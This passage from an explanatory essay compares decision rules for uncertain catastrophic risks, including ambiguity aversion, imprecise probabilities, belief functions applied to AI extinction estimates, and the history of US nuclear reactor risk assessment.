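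Buchak represents risk aversion by giving less weight to improvements that are unlikely to happen. In one illustration, she squares the probability, so an 80% chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts as 64%. For ambiguity, she supposes nobody knows how far a programme shifts the probability. An ambiguity-averse donor calculates the best and worst expected values and gives the worst more weight. The table applies these rules when the disaster and the wonderful event each start with a 5% chance, the unknown shift is anywhere from zero to 2 percentage points, and the worst expected value gets 75% of the weight.

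| Programme | Expected value | Risk aversion only | Ambiguity aversion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Existential lottery | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Risk aversion nearly doubles the value of the insurance because the insurance helps in the worst outcomes, but ambiguity aversion halves it because nobody knows how well the insurance works. With these numbers the two effects almost cancel out, and slightly different numbers would reverse the choice between insurance and malaria nets. A general appeal to caution is therefore not enough to justify a safety programme whose effects are uncertain. Its advocates need to specify whether they mean risk aversion or ambiguity aversion, and whether the hazard or the remedy is more uncertain.

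Ambiguity aversion can also be a reason to divide a budget. Buchak considers two charities whose success depends on rival theories. One has a 75% chance of working well and the other a 25% chance, but which is which depends on the theory that is correct. Giving $200 to either charity produces an expected gain of 2.5 or 3.5 units, while giving $100 to each produces an expected gain of 3 units under both theories. A donor who goes by the mean has no reason to prefer any of these options, but an ambiguity-averse donor will split the money. A developer who can't tell which of two accounts of a hazard is right could divide a safety budget in the same way.

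It is less clear whose attitude should count when the catastrophe would fall on other people. Buchak considers the giver's own attitude, the attitude of the people affected, and one that is correct for everyone. Many people are averse to both risk and ambiguity, so she thinks the first two would often lead to cautious choices.

### Plans that reverse themselves

Ellsberg also described a one-urn version that shows which rule of expected utility people break. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 60 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Each bet below pays 10 units if the ball drawn is one of the colours marked.

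| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An ambiguity-averse person prefers betting on "black" to betting on "red", since black has a known chance of one third. The same person prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", since 60 of the 90 balls are red or yellow. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets pay an extra 10 units for a yellow ball. This switch violates Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom of expected utility theory: if two bets pay the same on some event, what they pay there should not affect the choice between them.

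A defender of the switch can answer that the yellow payment does matter, because adding it to the bet on red turns an unknown chance into a known one. Klibanoff and colleagues call the case for violating the principle debatable, and claim only that many people would still think the violation justified after reflection.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion has absurd consequences once decisions unfold over time. Suppose you judge bets by their worst case, an extreme form of ambiguity aversion, and must bet that a drawn ball will be either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow". You prefer "red or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds and is worth 6.7 units. Before you choose, someone offers to tell you whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black is between one third and 1, and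 the chance of red is between zero and two thirds, so you switch to "black or yellow". Seen from the start, that bet has a worst-case value of only 3.3 units, so you would pay up to the difference, also about 3.3 units, not to be told.

For someone who maximises expected utility, free information never has negative value. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would consider it irrational to avoid information. They also object to the main alternative, in which an ambiguity-averse person sticks to the original plan by making later choices depend on the whole history of the decision. This makes the person sensitive to sunk costs. Someone who paid earlier to increase the prize for yellow might then bet on red, while someone who hadn't paid would bet on black, even though both now know the ball isn't yellow.

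Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the problem for the person in the urn example is an inability to commit to a plan, not a dislike of information. If they could commit in advance to "red or yellow", being told about the ball would do no harm, and in other problems it would help. He gives a variant in which the information is useful but the loss from being unable to commit exactly cancels the benefit. In his view, nobody can combine unrestricted ambiguity aversion with both sticking to plans and ignoring the past, and which two of the three to choose is a matter of taste.

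Siniscalchi shows that such behaviour is coherent, but it can make new evidence harder to use. A person who follows expected utility never needs to commit in advance to ignoring a free test result. An ambiguity-averse developer may need to commit to a response before seeing the result, and if they can't, they will sometimes be worse off by the standard they held before the test. This is a serious drawback when the main remedy for a wide interval is to keep testing.

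### Does the preference pay?

There is also a practical objection. In *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?*, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield challenges the idea that ambiguity aversion is ever desirable. That idea is the main practical reason people have given for making decisions with imprecise probabilities, so if she is right, they need a different reason.

In the two-urn case, a bettor can remove the uncertainty about the odds by tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or white from the unknown urn. If the share of black balls is p, the chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half for every p. Someone who can choose the colour this way has no reason to pay extra for the known urn. This method fails for a catastrophe, because a developer cannot toss a coin to decide whether the flaw will be harmful or beneficial.

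The exponential formula gives a more troubling result when there are many products. Suppose a company has 1,000 different products like the one in case B, each with an independent 10% chance of a flaw. About 100 will be flawed, so the expected loss from releasing each product once is almost certainly between 700 and 1,300 units. The ambiguity has largely averaged out across the products, but the formula with a = 0.2 still adds up the values for the individual products, which makes them equivalent to a sure loss of 2,470 units. A company using the formula would spend 2,000 units on safety measures to avoid a loss of about 1,000.

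The size of the stakes causes a similar problem. If every amount in case B doubles, so that the catastrophe costs 200 units and the measure 4, the developer with a = 0.1 switches from declining the measure to buying it. If every amount is ten times the original, the same developer would pay up to 77 units to avoid an expected loss of 10. As the stakes grow, the formula approaches the rule of judging each option by its worst hypothesis, even for someone only mildly averse to ambiguity. These faults make the exponential curve a poor guide to very large losses, though they are not necessarily faults of ambiguity aversion itself.

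Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid the unknown urn out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet may have rigged the odds, so it is sensible to avoid bets that the other side understands better. If that is the explanation, the habit is a mistake when the urn is filled fairly, but it may be sound when a company selling a product reports its own estimate of the risk. Someone maximizing expected utility would also be cautious then, because the company's interest in a low figure is a reason to trust that figure less.

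### A model that averages the worst hypotheses

A model from October 2026 avoids some of these faults. Van Oosten and Wang, whose work on expected shortfall came up earlier, set four conditions for any rule that combines a second-order distribution with an attitude to ambiguity:

- If the risk is known, the attitude makes no difference.
- A person who is neutral towards ambiguity uses the mean probabilities.
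- More aversion never makes an option look better.
- Spreading the hypotheses further apart around the same mean never makes an option look better.

They prove that the smooth model meets all four when people judge known risks by expected utility. It can fail when people use another measure, such as expected shortfall. Their alternative turns the second-order distribution into a range of probabilities, then judges each option by the worst probability in that range. They call this step an "ambiguity iron".

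In its simplest form, the top of the range is the average risk over the worst share 1 − β of the second-order distribution, where β measures ambiguity aversion. When β = 0, this is the mean. In case B with β = 0.6, the worst 40% of the distribution consists of the 10% in which the flaw exists and 30% in which it doesn't, so the average is 2.5%. The developer acts as if the expected loss were 2.5 units and buys the measure. The break-even value of β is 0.5. In case A the range is a single value, 1%, and the developer declines.

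Van Oosten and Wang compare this range with a credible interval. The two are identical for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and similar in their simulation of repeated draws, but they can differ widely for rare catastrophes. After 1,000 clean trials with the Beta(0.01, 1) prior, the 95% upper bound was below the mean of 0.001%. Averaging the worst 5% of the distribution gives about 0.02%. A developer who wants a cautious figure should prefer that average to the upper bound, because the average can never be lower than the mean.

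The method also corrects the odd result in which averaging expected shortfalls made B look safer than A. With β = 0.6, B comes to 50 units and A stays at 20. Changing the size of the stakes does not alter the decision, because the worst probability remains 2.5%.

The company with 1,000 products also gets a more sensible answer, but only if it considers them together. The worst 40% of possibilities for the whole set have an average expected loss of about 1,090 units, so the company declines to spend 2,000. If it considers the products one at a time, it buys all 1,000 measures. The four conditions don't determine whether it should consider the products together or separately. They also apply to one decision at a time, so they don't rule out the plan reversals that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe.

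### Is a made-up probability more rational?

The objections so far assume that a rational person at least has a second-order distribution. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) dispute that assumption in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage’s Axioms?* They imagine a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites", on a subject you know nothing about, and ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. You could pick a number and bet consistently with it, but they think it would be irrational to insist that it was your probability, because you have no reason to choose it over any other.

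Their more serious examples are a vaccine that prevents some deaths and causes others, in unknown proportions, and a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Gilboa and colleagues say that if a 90% chance of a weapon within a year favours war, a 20% chance favours peace, and the experts disagree, it would be irrational to assume 90% and act as if it were known. They think rationality requires beliefs to be justified by evidence as well as consistent with each other. When the two demands conflict, a person may reasonably give up some consistency, by keeping to the status quo or by planning for the worst case. They admit that neither approach is perfectly rational.

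The argument is strong against an arbitrary number, but it gives little support to the smooth model, which needs the distribution μ and, in case B, the 10% chance of a flaw. If the developer has good evidence for the 10%, the mean of 1% is justified too, and the complaint about invented numbers doesn't apply. If the 10% is a guess, the equivalent losses of 1.6 and 2.5 units depend on the same guess. Van Oosten and Wang's range has the same weakness because it also starts from a second-order distribution.

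A developer with a well-founded distribution therefore has little reason, other than a dislike of ambiguity, to decide by anything but the mean. A developer who acts on that dislike has to accept the problems it causes when plans unfold over time. The case for departing from the mean is stronger when the developer can't justify any particular probability for the flaw, but then there is no single distribution to put into either model.

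## Should belief about a catastrophe be a set of probabilities?

Every calculation about case B relied on a 10% chance that the product has a hidden flaw. Suppose instead, in case C, that the developer knows the risk per release is 10% with the flaw and zero without it, but has no evidence about how likely the flaw is. Some philosophers and statisticians think the developer's belief should then be a set of probabilities, containing every probability the evidence allows, rather than a single number. In case C the set contains every risk from 0 to 10%. The developer has no distribution over the values in this range, so it is not a credible interval and has no mean to act on.

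### The weight of evidence

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes pointed out that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way we gain "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this the weight of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a fair coin that you have seen tossed a hundred times with a coin of unknown bias. A single probability would be 50% for both, but a set of probabilities can express the difference, because it contains only 50% for the first coin and everything from 0 to 100% for the second.

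Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, quotes several defenders of this view before arguing against it. Isaac Levi held that even people capable of precise probabilities often ought not to have them. Peter Walley, who wrote an influential book on the theory, thought that people who lack information about something should have indeterminate beliefs about it. James Joyce objected that a precise probability commits people to very definite beliefs about repeated events. For example, someone who spreads belief evenly over the unknown coin's possible biases must be 80% sure that between 100 and 900 of the next 1,000 tosses will be heads, although they have never seen the coin tossed.

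Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* gives what may be the strongest argument for using a set of probabilities. If you have no opinion about a quantity, you should have none about its inverse either, because both describe the same fact. Suppose the developer knows only that the risk is between 1% and 10% per release, or one catastrophe in every 10 to 100 releases. Spreading belief evenly over the rates gives a mean risk of 5.5%, while spreading it evenly over the number of releases gives about 2.6%. A measure that costs 4 units would be worth buying at the first figure but not at the second, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer either description.

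Defenders of single probabilities reply that resilience already captures the weight of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that resilience can't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin. This objection works only if the preference is rational, which critics of ambiguity aversion deny. Chandler's argument doesn't depend on any such preference.

Levi also recommended sets of probabilities for groups whose members disagree. Suppose one expert gives each of two hazards a chance of one third, another gives each two thirds, and both consider the hazards independent. Averaging their views gives each hazard a 50% chance, but the chance of both is 28% instead of 25%, so the hazards are no longer independent, even though the experts agreed that they were. A Bayesian can accept this because if the first hazard strikes, the pessimist is more likely to be the better judge,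 and the second hazard should then seem more likely too.

### What the decision rules recommend

A set of probabilities does not settle what to do. In case C, the expected loss without the safety measure ranges from 0 to 10 units, and the measure costs 2 units. The developer needs a rule for comparing a range with a single number, and theorists have proposed several.

| Rule | How it works | Result in case C |
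|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss | Buy, at any price up to 10 units |
| Maximax | Choose the option with the smallest best-case expected loss | Decline |
| Hurwicz | Take a weighted average of the worst and best cases | Buy if the worst case has a weight above 0.2 |
| E-admissibility | Permit any option that is best under at least one probability in the set | Either |
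| Maximality | Permit any option unless some other option is better under every probability | Either |
| Interval dominance | Permit any option unless its best case is worse than another option's worst case | Either |

A developer who uses maximin would pay ten times as much for the measure as a developer in case B who uses the mean. The Hurwicz rule gives the unprotected release a value of 10 times the weight placed on the worst case, which equals the price of the measure when the weight is 0.2. The evidence doesn't determine this weight, which reflects how cautious the developer is.

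The last three rules allow the developer either to buy the measure or to decline it at any price between 0 and 10 units. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent developer would buy the measure after a small price cut, while these rules still allow either choice when the price falls from 2 units to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia regards this as a merit because it reflects how little the evidence supports. But the developer still has to buy the measure or release the product unprotected, and needs some other basis for choosing.

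The permissive rules can give different results when there are more than two options. Suppose a cheaper measure costs 1.2 units and halves the risk. Buying nothing is better than buying this measure if the risk is below 2.4%, and buying the full measure is better if the risk is above 1.6%. The cheaper measure is therefore never the best option, and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because neither alternative is better across the whole range. Interval dominance would even permit the developer to pay 1 unit for a measure that does nothing.

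Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, avoids that last absurdity by first removing any option that is worse than another whatever happens. He then applies the rules to six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximin and maximax each leave one bet, E-admissibility three, maximality four and interval dominance five. An advantage of the permissive rules is that narrowing the set of probabilities can only shorten the list of permitted options. Maximin usually picks a single option even under complete ignorance, which suits someone who has to act but doesn't show how little they know.

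### What fixes the ends of the range?

Under maximin, only the top of the range matters to the developer in case C. If the flaw might make the risk 20% instead of 10%, they would pay up to 20 units for the measure. If they could not rule out that the flaw makes catastrophe certain, they would pay up to 100 units, the entire loss they want to avoid.

Carr turns this into a general objection by asking how evidence too poor to single out one probability could single out one range. Someone who thinks the evidence requires a range of 0.2 to 0.8 has to explain why 0.2 to 0.80001 would be wrong. They might answer that several ranges are acceptable. But a defender of single numbers could say the same about numbers, and the argument for ranges would then lose its force.

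Sometimes the evidence does fix the ends. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards fail together, and the developer knows from long experience that each fails in 10% of releases. If P(X) and P(Y) are the two failure probabilities, the laws of probability alone require that

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

The risk is therefore between 0 and 10%, the same range as in case C. If the failures are independent, it is 1%, the same as in cases A and B. A developer who assumes independence will decline the measure, and if the assumption is wrong, the risk could be ten times as high. Here the range is a useful warning, and its ends come from well-measured failure rates rather than guesses. But people seldom have such rates for unprecedented catastrophes. If each rate might be 20%, the top of the range doubles to 20%.

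Carr thinks poor evidence should at most make one uncertain about which credence (degree of belief) one ought to have. A developer who can't tell whether the evidence supports a risk of 0.1%, 1% or 5% could weight each figure and act on the average. Equal weights give 2.03%, just enough to justify the measure, while weights of 40%, 40% and 20% give 1.44%, which is too low.

These weights are no easier to defend than the ends of a range, but they have the practical advantage that a far-fetched possibility has only a small effect. Adding a 20% risk with a weight of 1% raises the second average to 1.63%, whereas adding the same risk to the set in case C doubles what a developer using maximin would pay.

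### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that sets of probabilities lead people to turn down a sure gain. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on an event about which you know almost nothing. The first loses 10 units if the event happens and wins 15 if it doesn't. The second wins 15 if the event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't. You know from the start that you will get both offers. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5 units, so refusing both looks irrational.

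Someone with a single probability never refuses both bets. They accept the first if they think the event is less than 60% likely and the second if they think it is more than 40% likely, and every probability meets at least one condition. For someone whose set runs from 0 to 100%, the expected gain from each bet ranges from −10 to 15 units. Refusing each bet on its own then seems permissible, and Elga concluded that no plausible rule for sets could forbid refusing both.

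Chandler replied that maximin does rule it out, if you think ahead and trust yourself to choose rationally later. If you take the first bet, adding the second guarantees you 5 units, so you can expect to take it too. If you refuse the first bet, you will also refuse the second, because its worst case is −10, and you will end with nothing. A sure 5 is better than nothing, so you take the first bet.

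He also proved that E-admissibility does not avoid the problem. Suppose a committee has two members, one certain that the event will happen and the other certain that it won't. Neither can predict whether you will accept the second bet, so both put the chance at 50%. The first member expects you to lose 2.5 units if you accept the first bet and to gain 7.5 if you refuse it, so refusing is permissible. When the second bet comes, the other member thinks it will lose, so refusing is permissible again. E-admissibility therefore permits you to refuse both bets, even though neither member would recommend doing so.

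The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Elga acknowledged the point about decision rules in an erratum. It adds that his argument, if it worked, would equally show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. The bets still show a weakness in the permissive rules. A developer using E-admissibility can justify each in a series of safety decisions by a different probability, and end up with a programme that makes no sense under any of them.

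### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can also turn a precise probability into a wide range, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it with a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. The friend then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim facing up. Before the toss, your probability of heads was 50%. Now the coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, and since your probability for the claim ranges from 0 to 100%, so does your probability of heads. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up.

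The same effect can distort a safety decision. Suppose the product in case B has a known 10% chance of a flaw, and the measure costs 1.5 units. The expected loss is 1 unit, so the developer declines the measure. The product also has a warning light that comes on for half of all such products, but nobody knows whether it comes on more often for flawed products or sound ones. If it comes on for every flawed product, seeing it on raises the chance of a flaw to 20%. If it comes on for none of them, seeing it on lowers the chance to zero. Seeing the light off also leaves a range of zero to 20%.

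Whatever the light shows, the expected loss then ranges from 0 to 2 units, so a developer using maximin buys the measure for 1.5 units. Before seeing it, they would have declined the measure and accepted an expected loss of 1 unit. They would therefore pay up to 0.5 units not to see the light. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's bettor avoided information for the same reason, and Chandler notes that critics of maximin cite this kind of behaviour as an objection.

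One defence is that the light might matter, and that people with different views about it would reasonably disagree more after seeing it. That explains why the range widens, but it doesn't make it sensible for the developer to buy the measure when they knew in advance that they would buy it whatever the light showed.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that people who use sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant, because this avoids dilation. There is a theorem that free evidence is always worth having, and *Can free evidence be bad?* confirms that it does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories. A developer with a single probability for each way the light might work does not have this problem. If they consider it equally likely to favour flawed and sound products, they ignore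 it and keep their probability at 1%.

### Evidence that leaves the range unchanged

A very wide set can also make learning impossible, a problem known as inertia. In case C the set includes a 100% probability of the flaw, and no number of clean releases can lower a probability of 100%. Suppose the product has gone through 1,000 unprotected releases without a catastrophe. A flawed product would have less than a 1 in 10⁴⁵ chance of doing that. Yet the set still contains every risk from 0 to 10%, so a developer using maximin would still pay up to 10 units for the measure.

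Walley accepted that complete ignorance has this result and recommended starting from a set that is almost as wide. If the flaw's starting probability is at most 99%, the developer stops buying the 2-unit measure after 57 clean releases, compared with 79 if the limit is 99.9%. Nobody could defend the choice between these limits from evidence, yet it changes the decision for 22 releases. In practice, a developer who uses maximin might never stop buying the measure, because they buy it from the start and clean releases provide no evidence about the flaw while the measure removes the risk.

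A newer proposal, Alpha Cut, discards the probabilities that predicted the evidence badly. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) sets the cutoff at 75%, which removes any member of the set that gave the evidence less than 75% of the probability that the best member gave it. If the developer in case C applies this rule to the whole record at once, they stop buying after 10 clean releases. With a cutoff of 50%, they stop after 18, so the decision depends on another number that the evidence doesn't supply.

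Under Alpha Cut, a range can also stop narrowing even as evidence accumulates. Peden and colleagues imagine a coin that lands heads 200 times in a row. Someone who starts from complete ignorance and uses the 75% cutoff moves to a range of 75% to 100% for the probability of heads after the first toss, and the other 199 tosses don't change it. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior reaches 99.5%.

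### Precise and imprecise learners compared

How much harm such problems do in practice is partly an empirical question. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, describes simulations that address it. In each game, a player saw four tosses of a coin of unknown bias and could then bet on the next toss or abstain. The odds varied at random from game to game, and players remembered all earlier tosses. Each test lasted 1,000 games, with coins whose chance of heads was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. One player, called Stan, started with a uniform prior and maximised expected winnings. The others used sets of probabilities with nine different decision rules.

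Stan won more on average than any other player. Some players matched Stan on the less biased coins, but none did better on any coin. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, which is surprising, since caution is a common argument for using sets of probabilities. Players who abstained when the evidence was unclear missed bets that Stan could already make profitably, so they had smaller winnings to cover later losses.

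Peden and colleagues explain the gap with a worked example from a later version of the test. The true chance of heads is 90%, and eight of the first nine tosses have landed heads. Stan puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 82%. The imprecise player's range runs from 8% to 98%. This player, called Optimist, uses the Hurwicz rule with a weight of three quarters on the best case. At that game's odds a bet on heads has a true expected gain of 0.2 and a bet on tails an expected loss of 0.2. Stan bets on heads and Optimist bets on tails. (In case C, Optimist's weights would value the unprotected release at a loss of 2.5 units, so even Optimist would buy the safety measure.)

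The imprecise players learned slowly because of the priors they started with. These ran from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), and each counts as much as 100 imaginary tosses. After n real tosses, the range of probabilities is still 98/(100 + n) wide, or 49 percentage points after 100 tosses. A narrower set would have done better but implied more knowledge than the players had. Radzvilas and colleagues call this the ambiguity dilemma.

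The results count against sets of probabilities where feedback is fast and no single loss is ruinous. They have less bearing on catastrophes, because a precise learner has no advantage in speed when there is almost nothing to learn from. Stan's uniform prior did well because a few dozen tosses were enough to correct it, and no coin had a chance of heads below 10%. After 1,000 trials of a dangerous system without a failure, a uniform prior still gives a mean risk a hundred times as high as the one from a prior weighted toward near-perfect safety.

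### Higher stakes, more confidence

With a single set of probabilities, the developer must either accept a judgement or give it up. In case C, they might think 1% is the most reasonable figure for the risk but have little confidence in it, and a range of 0 to 10% leaves out the 1% estimate. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, replaces the single set with a series of sets, each inside the next. The developer might hold with low confidence that the risk is 1%, with medium confidence that it is between 0.5% and 3%, and with high confidence that it is between 0 and 10%.

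Hill's principle is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it may guide a decision. The stakes determine which set of probabilities the developer uses, and the developer then applies an ordinary decision rule, such as maximin, to that set. Suppose a safety measure always costs 2% of the loss it would prevent. For a minor accident, the developer uses the 1% figure and declines the measure. For a serious accident, they use the range that ends at 3% and buy it. For the worst catastrophes, they use the range that ends at 10% and would pay up to 10% of the loss.

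Under ordinary maximin, the most someone will pay for a bet is the same fraction of the prize whatever the stakes. Hill thinks this is too strict. In his example, an urn holds 100 black and white balls, at least 10 of them black. You have drawn twice, putting the ball back each time, and one ball was black. You might refuse to pay more than $1 million for a bet that pays $10 million on black, but be willing to pay more than 10 cents for one that pays $1. Hill deliberately makes decisions depend on the size of the stakes and lets the decision-maker choose how. The exponential formula for ambiguity aversion also had this dependence, but only as a side effect of a convenient curve.

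His model also divides the work sensibly. Experts report the nested ranges, and officials decide how much confidence a decision of a given importance requires. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, already reports in a similar form. For example, it may call a finding "likely" and state that it has medium confidence in that finding.

For catastrophic risk, however, the model runs into the earlier difficulty, because it uses the widest range for the highest stakes, and the evidence does least to fix the ends of that range. The result also depends on how a company groups its decisions. A company may decline protection for every one of 1,000 releases if it treats them as separate small decisions, yet buy protection for all of them if it treats them as one large decision.

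### Belief functions

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends another way to represent ignorance: belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 corresponds to the three unseen sides.

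For a catastrophe, Lohn writes these judgements as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, adding up to 1. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates a probability as C / (C + N), which gives 1/3 for the star. Very different states of knowledge can have the same probability, since this formula gives 0.25 both for [0.25, 0.75, 0], which has no ignorance, and for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost all ignorance.

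This can help to locate a disagreement. Lohn starts from a survey in which sceptics' and worried experts' probabilities of AI-caused extinction differed by a factor of 250. He shows that both groups could have the same tiny Belief in extinction and differ only in how strong they think the evidence against it is. To find out, he suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

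Combining the answers is harder. Suppose two experts assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to it not happening, their answers partly conflict, and the conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what remains, giving a probability of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance instead, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

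Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because it treats each expert as bringing separate evidence against the catastrophe. If the experts have read the same papers, the rule counts that evidence twice. Lohn recommends a kind of averaging for such cases, and he acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming to have several methods that give such different results.

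Suppose the developer has a single triplet and must decide whether to take the measure, which breaks even at a risk of 2%. Case C corresponds to [0, 0.9, 0.1], because the risk is at least zero and at most 10%. The probability to act on depends on how the developer treats the 0.1 assigned to ignorance.

| Treatment of ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
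| Count it all as safe (Belief) | 25% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Divide it in the same ratio as the evidence (Lohn's formula) | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Divide it equally | 25% | 49.9% | 5% |
| Count it all as dangerous (Plausibility) | 25% | 99.7% | 10% |

In a footnote, Lohn compares ignorance to a uniform prior of 0.5. That fits the third row, where the second triplet comes to about one half, better than his own formula. In case C the developer has no positive evidence of danger, so the formula gives a probability of zero and the developer would decline the measure at any price, whereas an equal split would justify buying it. The first row amounts to maximax, the third to the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, and the last to maximin, so a developer who reports a triplet still has to choose among the same rules.

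Lohn presents belief functions mainly as a way to think and communicate about risk, and for that purpose the triplets are more informative than a single number. But he expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive policy. Officials who responded that way would be using maximin, perhaps without realising it. The same reasoning would apply to any hazard that nobody has yet studied, because its Plausibility is 100%.

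## Did regulators of reactors and toxic chemicals use the mean or an upper bound?

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares a reactor's mean risk with the agency's safety goals, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built its estimates for cancer-causing chemicals largely from upper bounds. Each agency has since made some use of the other's approach.

### The error bands of the Reactor Safety Study

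Early reactor regulators did not use probabilities. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025, they imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about the consequences and relied on several layers of protection. In 1975 a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study, the first attempt to calculate a reactor's overall risk. The team used event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and trace what might happen next, and fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its causes. It combined the probabilities along the branches to calculate the probability of a core melt. The safety official Stephen Hanauer had come to support the plan, though the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes his doubt: "Do we dare undertake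 such a study till we really know how?"

The team's median was about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, uncertain by a factor of 5 either way. The NRC announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. After a congressman expressed misgivings, it asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The committee could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but was certain that the error bands were too narrow (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Data were scarce, and the team had handled common causes of failure badly and examined only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others.

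One of its calculations estimated how often three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the chain reaction, would fail together. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred disables every rod, they fail together once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two bounds, which is 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have been 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

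The geometric mean of the two bounds is the median of a lognormal curve drawn through them. If the bounds are the curve's 5th and 95th percentiles, its mean is about 7 in a million, which is above the upper bound. Lewis and colleagues thought it better in such cases to give bounds instead of a single number, and to carry the bounds through the calculation to see whether they affect the conclusion. But they added that bounds must be fairly narrow to be useful, and these differ by a factor of a million.

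The width of the error bands also affected the mean. Some readers mistook the study's medians for means and so underestimated its failure rates. If the core-melt frequency has a lognormal distribution with the study's median, the mean is about 1 in 12,000 per year with an uncertainty factor of 5 and 1 in 7,500 with a factor of 10. The NRC later chose 1 in 10,000 as its benchmark, so a modest correction to the width would have moved the study's mean from below the benchmark to above it.

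A risk estimate may be too high even when its uncertainty range is too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

In a policy statement of January 1979, the NRC accepted the committee's findings and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. It allowed staff to keep using the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents. Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The study's ranking of dangers had been more useful than its total, because it had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to that finding.

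### Why the safety goals use the mean

The accident increased the pressure on the NRC to say how safe a reactor had to be. In 1980 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed limits on the expected values of several risks. The committee knew the estimates would be very uncertain, but argued that an expected value, as a weighted average, already reflects some of that uncertainty. For each risk, it proposed a goal and a higher limit that no plant should exceed.

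The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, also favoured means. It pointed out that a regulator who used more conservative estimates should set higher limits. How strict a limit is depends on which estimate is compared with it. When the uncertainty factor is 10, the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is 3.8 times its mean, so applying a limit to the 95th percentile is almost four times as strict as applying it to the mean.

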